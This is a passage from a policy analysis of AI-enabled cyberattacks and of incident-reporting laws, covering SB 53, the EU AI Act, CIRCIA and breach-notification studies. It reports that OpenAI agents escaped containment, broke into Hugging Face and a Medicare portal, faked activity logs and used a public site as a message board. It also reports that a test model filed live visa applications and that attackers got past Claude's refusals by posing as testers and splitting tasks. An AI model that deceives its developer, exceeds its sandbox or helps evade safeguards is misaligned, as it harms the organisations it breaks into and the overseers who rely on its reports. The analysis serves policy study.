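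Nx had much less time than 43 days. *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* (2025), by the security vendor Safety, dates the flawed check to the afternoon of 21 August. Khan, the researcher who later reported Cline's flaw, pointed out the Nx flaw publicly about six hours later. The Nx team tried to undo the change the next day, but the flawed version remained accessible, and attackers used it on 24 August. Nx reacted faster than almost any patching rule would require. Tighter permissions would have helped more, because they would have been in place before anyone knew about the flaw.

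Patching quickly also conflicts with waiting a day or more to avoid malicious releases. An organisation that installs every update immediately would have installed the altered LiteLLM, while one that waits two weeks gives attackers that long to exploit a published flaw. A sensible compromise is to delay all updates except those that fix flaws attackers are already exploiting, but a small firm may have nobody to identify them.

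### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

The firewall attacks appear to be one of two examples in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO found that AI increases the reach and impact of traditional attacks. It helps attackers write convincing phishing messages, make fake audio and video, target attacks more precisely and work faster. GAO also identified a trend towards AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human help.

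An attacker who can try more targets will break into more of them, even if the success rate stays low. Suppose one firewall in 200 has an exposed management page and a guessable password. Somebody who can test 1,000 firewalls will get into about five. With AI to write and run the tools, the same person might test 100,000 and get into about 500, without getting any better at breaking into well-defended ones. If half the owners of the weak firewalls then fixed their settings, the attacker would lose about 250 victims, compared with two or three without AI. Basic controls therefore prevent more break-ins when attackers can test more targets, at least when the attacker is as limited as the one AWS described.

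GAO's second example is a more difficult problem. In June 2026 investigators found that an attacker had used several AI agents to look for new malware techniques in published security research, try them against different security products and report the results. Detection tools are less dependable if attackers can rehearse against them first. Rehearsing helps less against limits on what an account may do, because those limits work whether or not anyone recognises the attack.

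AI also helps defenders, who GAO says use it to search source code for flaws, scan networks for newly discovered weaknesses and get through large amounts of network data quickly. But they have no widely accepted way to evaluate how good generative AI is at attack or defence, so buyers have trouble telling whether a product works. The experts GAO consulted also mentioned cost, a shortage of people with AI skills, and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing systems. Some of the obstacles they raised, including outdated frameworks, fragmented regulation and too little data sharing, bear directly on the debate about the frameworks.

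GAO based these findings on a literature review, interviews with people in government, industry and universities, and a multi-day expert meeting. These methods show what informed people think, but they don't measure how much AI has helped attackers or defenders. GAO lists 16 policy options without choosing between them. One is to apply fundamental security practices better, and another is to harmonise cybersecurity requirements, so supporters of voluntary frameworks and supporters of binding duties can both cite the report.

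The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, predict in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* that advances in frontier AI will probably favour attackers in the near term, because they reduce the time, expertise and effort that an attack requires. The Academies want baseline security to rise across society. The firewall case also suggests a need for this, since the attacker kept finding organisations below the baseline.

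### What model developers' restraint can do

Developers can make their models less useful to attackers by training them to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious use, banning accounts, and holding back their strongest models, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. US law doesn't require most of these measures, so they work much like another voluntary framework, except that they protect even people who have never heard of them.

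Anthropic's handling of the espionage campaign shows some of the benefits. It noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Without that monitoring, the campaign would probably have gone on longer, and some of the victims might not have known about it. Anthropic also published enough detail for others to learn from. But the group had broken into several organisations before Anthropic acted.

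The group had got past Claude's training by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. It also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless alone. This is hard for any developer to prevent, because real security testers make the same requests, and a model that refused them all would be much less useful to defenders.

Federal investigators have found similar weaknesses outside cybersecurity. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop GAO staff from developing detailed attack plans. The tests show that safeguards at all four companies can fail even on a subject where every developer has strong reasons to get them right. Because the tests didn't cover hacking, they don't show how well the same products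 resist requests for help with a cyberattack.

An attacker can also switch to another AI service. The firewall attacker used one as the main assistant and turned to a second for help when stuck inside a victim's network. If three companies each have an independent 80% chance of catching an attacker, one who tries each in turn has a 49% chance of getting past at least one. The companies would do better if the first to catch the attacker told the other two what to look for, which is an argument for developers to share information. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only what the group did with Claude.

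Stolen accounts make bans even less useful. An AI company that bans an account may cut off the victim of a theft while the attacker moves on to the next stolen login. The Nx attackers didn't need to steal an account for the AI part of their plan, because their malicious code tried to use AI tools that software developers had already installed and signed in to. The requests would have come from an ordinary customer's usual computer, so the AI company would have had no reason to distrust the account. It could still have refused the requests if its model detected their purpose.

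A developer also can't ban anyone from a model whose weights are public. People can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. Because the developer can't recall copies once they are out, its main chance to prevent misuse comes before release, when it can decide what to train the model on and whether to publish the weights. Restraint at the companies with the strongest models therefore gives defenders a head start only until models with public weights can do the same things.

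The head start helps most against attackers who depend heavily on AI. AWS found that the firewall attacker relied on AI services at every stage and couldn't fix attack code that failed. Losing access to good models might have ended that campaign, whereas a state-sponsored group can usually fall back on skilled staff. Developers' restraint also doesn't stop attacks that don't need AI. Attackers could steal LiteLLM's credentials because a scanner had access to them, regardless of what any model would have helped with.

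Anthropic continues to find people who misuse its models. An online index of malware research lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. Some of these groups may not have been hackers, and a higher number could just as easily result from better detection as from more misuse.

### Attacks that nobody published

Five attacks are a small, non-random sample. People learned about the malicious packages partly because public registries let outsiders inspect what a project publishes. An attacker who quietly takes data from one company's AI system leaves nothing for outsiders to inspect, and the company may not notice the theft or may not disclose it.

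Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders in the 2025 attacks it investigated went undiscovered for a median of 14 days, up from 11. Positive Technologies' summary gives periods of up to four months for espionage. Some attacks from late 2026 are therefore probably still under way. NIST also expected, in the draft Profile, that many AI-enabled attacks would go undetected until defenders better understood how attackers use AI.

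Unpublished attacks probably differ from the published ones. AWS learned so much about the firewall attacker because that attacker left unencrypted plans on an open server. A more careful attacker wouldn't have done that, and would probably also have been better at getting past basic controls. The published cases may therefore make those controls look more effective against skilled attackers than they are.

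Successful defences are also missing from the record, because failed attacks rarely become case studies. This makes it hard to tell from victims alone whether a control works. Suppose a control is useless and nine in ten organisations lack it. There is a 59% chance that five victims chosen at random would all lack it, and someone reading their post-mortems could wrongly conclude that it would have protected them.

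The companies that run login systems and firewalls could supply much of the missing data, because they can see failed attacks as well as successful ones. Without naming customers, one of them could publish how many of the accounts targeted in a single campaign had a second proof of identity, how many didn't, and how many of each the attacker got into. Nobody has an equivalent record for prompt injection yet, but AI companies could build one from the hostile messages their customers' agents receive, if those customers agreed to share them.

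## Whether binding rules have worked better

A law could make companies hand over some of this missing evidence. Several laws already require reports of serious AI incidents, and data breach laws are old enough for researchers to measure some of their effects.

### What the reporting laws require

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incidents" that cause one of four listed kinds of harm | "Without undue delay" |
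| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours |
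| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Larger organisations in critical industries | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment |

None of these laws covers the online shop. If a stranger's email caused the shop's AI agent to issue a £900 refund, the shop would have to report the incident only if some other law applied, such as one on personal data.

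Maximum penalties are much higher in Europe than in California or New York. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and it applies to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million. New York's attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would therefore risk up to $600 million in Europe and $1 million in California for the same failure to report. Private plaintiffs can't sue under the New York law, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, which should make companies slightly less afraid to report frankly.

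CIRCIA is the broadest of the five, but nobody has to report under it until CISA's detailed rules take effect. Congress passed the Act in March 2022. CISA proposed the rules in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing them. In December 2026, more than four and a half years after the Act passed, Leiserson was still urging the government to implement it, so Burlison's estimate that a law takes two to three years looks optimistic here.

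The delay also postpones a test of whether companies that have to report are candid when they don't fear punishment. CIRCIA could provide that test because it bars regulators from using a company's report against it and keeps the report out of court.

### California's threshold

The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

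- somebody accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

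A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. The 2026 break-ins resemble this in every respect except size. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion.

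The item on deception is the closest fit, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The state would still have to conclude that the deception made a disaster on that scale materially more likely. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He said this 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, but his office hadn't changed its position when Mission Local asked in September. Mission Local reported that the incidents at Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the law.

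SB 53's item on model weights matters more for human attackers. If a criminal group copied a frontier developer's whole model, the law would require an incident report only if the theft led to an injury. Any injury would probably come months later, when somebody used the stolen model, and the developer might never connect it to the theft.

Legislators chose this threshold, and an analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face case. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and since the hack they have called for strengthening SB 53.

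New York and Illinois will require reports much sooner, but a shorter deadline makes no difference to an incident that falls outside the definition. New York does improve on California in one way, because a developer there must report when it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, and can't wait until it is certain. New York's Department of Financial Services might also clarify hard cases, since it has broad powers to write rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But all three states' rules on incident reporting could be overridden before then by a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

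Nobody outside the California government can say how well SB 53 is working for the incidents it covers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". From January 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports it has reviewed. If the first summary lists no reports, there may have been no qualifying incidents, or developers may not have reported them.

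Besides its reporting rule, SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and to follow what they publish. In the scoring by Wang and colleagues, companies showed the least evidence of meeting their commitment on weights, so repeating that exercise on documents from 2026 would be an easy way to test whether the law changed anything. However, each developer still writes its own security plan and can make compliance easier by promising less.

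General laws have so far produced more visible action than SB 53, California's AI law. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes a letter of 3 August in which 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident, citing possible violations of consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August. California's attorney general issued one on 30 September over several incidents, including the one SB 53 didn't cover. Chilson could fairly cite these actions as existing law being applied, although a subpoena only demands evidence and doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

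The White House has asked for more than any of these statutes requires. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was meant to use failed to load. The White House task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A few days later it put a defence official in charge of designing a way for developers to report them. No reporting statute backs this demand, and the visa applications, none of which the department processed, would fall far below California's threshold.

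GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending the laws to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. That would cover every case discussed here. If the companies' researchers are right about how often agents escape, it could also bring in thousands of reports a year, more than a state emergency office could investigate. GovAI would require independent investigations only for sufficiently serious incidents, which would still require a threshold, though a more sensible one.

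### The first European test

The EU's AI Act has come closer to producing consequences. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The first round of requests under the Act covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), evaluation by outsiders, and how providers monitor the use of their models.

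Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. By then the Office had held its enforcement powers for 18 weeks without announcing a finding or a fine against either company. That isn't slow for a regulator, but the first test has no result yet.

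The companies have two plausible defences. One is that nothing they did caused a "serious incident". The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

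Harm to property seems the category most likely to cover what happened to Hugging Face, whose servers the agents took over and whose private code they downloaded. But the definition of a serious incident doesn't say whether copied code counts as harmed property. Fischer and Presta point out that Commission guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

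The other defence is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks this exemption probably puts the case outside the reporting duty. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased model carried out most of the breach. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe.

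The exemption also doesn't cover real-world testing. An agent that is breaking into another company's servers can hardly still be in a laboratory test, whatever its developer intended. But the containment failure that let it out, which a regulator would most like to prevent, happened inside the laboratory. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". According to Stanciuc, the Commission may also be able to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment, whether or not a report was due.

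OpenAI's filings suggest that it reads the reporting duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages that its agents had targeted in May, or about a German-language website that the agents had used as a message board. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article by a consultant, says OpenAI did report the German-language website. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable, because a Commission spokesperson answered its questions about OpenAI's filings. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems case. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm their claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there.

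Under a binding duty, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim had already announced, but filed nothing on two incidents that outsiders brought to light. Its voluntary disclosures seem to follow much the same pattern. OpenAI may not have been required to report either of those two incidents, in which case the problem is the definition of a reportable incident. The Hugging Face break-in was also the most serious of the three, so severity could explain the difference just as well as publicity.

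### A voluntary code inside a binding law

The EU's AI Act leaves many practical details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary; OpenAI signed it and Meta refused.

Unlike the UK Code, the EU code is backed by a law that companies must follow even if they ignore the code. Article 55 of the AI Act lets providers rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, until a formal European standard replaces it. A provider that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta could therefore reject the code but still had to comply with the Act. Ohio's safe harbour is weaker in this respect, because Ohio's Act doesn't require anyone to have a security programme.

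The code sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". After learning that its model was involved, a signatory should send an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for the other listed harms. A signatory will find it harder to argue that a serious breach isn't reportable, because the code mentions cybersecurity breaches and the Act's definition doesn't.

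The code also says that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That should reassure a company's lawyers somewhat, but it doesn't stop a regulator from investigating what the report describes, and it has no effect on an American court.

Hennis draws attention to near misses, which the code mentions three times and the Act never mentions. Under the code, a near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, but not to notify the AI Office. OpenAI's discovery in May that an agent had reached the internet would fit this category well. It could have required the company to review its precautions two months before the Hugging Face break-in, without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

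This arrangement partly answers the objections that law is too slow and too uniform, but nobody has yet shown that it works. Under the code, watching public forums is one of the ways a signatory may monitor its models after release. OpenAI's agents were using a public website as a message board in the spring, and the public learned of it from Reuters in September. According to Hennis, OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks by then. Because this monitoring method is optional, OpenAI could have skipped it and still complied with the code.

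### The Medicare portal under each rule

In the Medicare case, these laws would have changed little even if OpenAI had followed all of them. OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August 2026, so the dates below count from then.

| Rule | Would OpenAI have owed a report? | Latest date, if so |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Doubtful. Nobody was hurt, the portal wasn't seriously disrupted, and OpenAI found no sign of access to patients' records | No fixed date |
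| EU code of practice | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the model was on the EU market | 17 August |
| California's SB 53 | No. There were no injuries, no damage near $1 billion and no known deception of OpenAI | 27 August |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | No. They weren't in force, and their definition is essentially California's | 15 August |
| CIRCIA | No. Its rules weren't in force, and the duty falls on the organisation under attack | None for OpenAI |

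OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. If California's definition had covered the incident, the California report would have been due two weeks before that email, and the report under the code would have been due more than three weeks before it.

But those reports would have gone to officials in Sacramento or Brussels. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the organisation its agent broke into. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, and it lets California pass them to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but doesn't list Australia. OpenAI could have met every deadline in the table while the flaw in the portal remained exploitable by anyone who found it.

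The deadlines also start only when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. This may slightly discourage companies from searching their old logs, since finding an incident could start a deadline. GovAI proposes specifying which data developers must keep and making it easier to trace an agent to its developer. These changes would do more to prevent delays like the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the break-in than shortening the deadline again would.

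### What older duties changed

The clearest effect of a binding duty is on how many incidents organisations report. Until February 2018, Australian organisations could choose whether to tell the privacy regulator about most data breaches. In the first full year of the compulsory scheme, the regulator received 964 notifications, according to its 12-month report (2019). That was 712% more than in the previous 12 months, which implies a voluntary total of about 119. Breaches surely didn't increase eightfold in a year, so most of the rise must be breaches that organisations would previously have kept to themselves, though some probably came from publicity and from cautious firms reporting trivial cases.

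The same thing happened within one company in 2005, after criminals had obtained personal records from ChoicePoint, an American data broker. The company at first wrote to about 35,000 people in California, then the only state with a notification law. It told roughly 110,000 people elsewhere only after a public outcry.

This evidence should apply fairly well to AI where the duty is as clear as it was in those cases. A firm can usually tell whether someone took its customers' records, but it is much harder to decide whether a model's behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company with doubts can nearly always find a reason not to report.

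There is less evidence on spending. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (2019), Murciano-Goroff used the age of firms' web-server software as a sign of how much they invested in security, and found that notification laws led to only a small improvement. Outsiders can observe server software, unlike security budgets, but it is a narrow part of security, and firms may have spent more on other parts.

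Security investment may also be less effective when regulation compels it. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared US healthcare organisations using a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how different factors affect the rate of breaches over time. Organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures afterwards than those that invested in response to one. This benefit was smaller when regulatory pressure prompted the investment.

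This result doesn't show that voluntary rules protect more people, although defenders of voluntary frameworks can cite it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 of 100 equally exposed hospitals would buy a control by choice and cut their breaches by 30%. Total breaches would fall by 12%. If a law made all 100 buy it and the control cut breaches by only 20%, the total would fall by 20%. The law would do worse only if the control cut breaches by less than 12% when it was compulsory. Hospitals that invest by choice may also just be more careful, which is the same problem as with the Cyber Essentials insurance figure.

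Kwon and Johnson's later study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), looked at a process closer to certification, in which hospitals formally declared that they had met federal standards for electronic health records. The standards included a security requirement and came with government payments. The study matched these hospitals with similar ones that hadn't made the declaration and compared how each group's breaches changed. Breaches by outsiders fell in the short term but did not fall further the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. The study found no link between the declaration and malicious breaches by insiders.

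The hospitals' experience is probably the best guide to what certification against the European AI standard might do, because a hospital, like an online shop, mostly uses technology that other companies make. But the hospitals were protecting records with controls that security teams already understood, which isn't the case with prompt injection, so a certificate for an AI agent could easily achieve less.

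A rule can also steer organisations towards whatever it rewards. Many state notification laws exempted encrypted data. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) found that hospitals that installed encryption software didn't have fewer publicised data losses overall, and were more likely to report losses involving fraud or missing computers. Staff may have taken less care once they thought the data was safe. An AI law that excused any company with a certified sandbox could have the same effect.

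*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, gives the best-known estimate of how a legal duty affects the public. States passed notification laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that had just adopted a law and states that hadn't. They used complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 and accounted for lasting differences between states and for national trends. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

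That is a small benefit. The researchers cite an estimate that breaches caused up to 35% of known identity theft cases, which would make the reduction about 2% of the total. The true effect could be larger. People who receive a notice may become more likely to file a complaint, and a national company that had to notify Californians might improve its security everywhere, including in the states used for comparison.

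The study can't separate two ways the laws might work. Firms may protect data better to avoid sending embarrassing letters, or people who get a letter may cancel their cards before thieves use them. The second only works if the warning reaches somebody who can act on it. Services Australia could have closed its portal within hours of a clear warning. The AI laws require reports to regulators instead, so they leave out the direct warning, which may have produced much of the benefit.

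Researchers will struggle to repeat that study for AI. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect later than California's, but the same few frontier developers operate in all three states and California's law already covers them, so there will be no unregulated group to compare them with. It would be easier to study a law that covered businesses using AI agents and took effect in some states before others, since there are thousands of such businesses and attackers already target them.

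Binding duties have been shown to make organisations report far more incidents. The evidence that they increase security spending or reduce harm is weaker and comes entirely from data breaches, and the effects are modest. No study has yet shown that a binding duty has improved reporting or security for AI.
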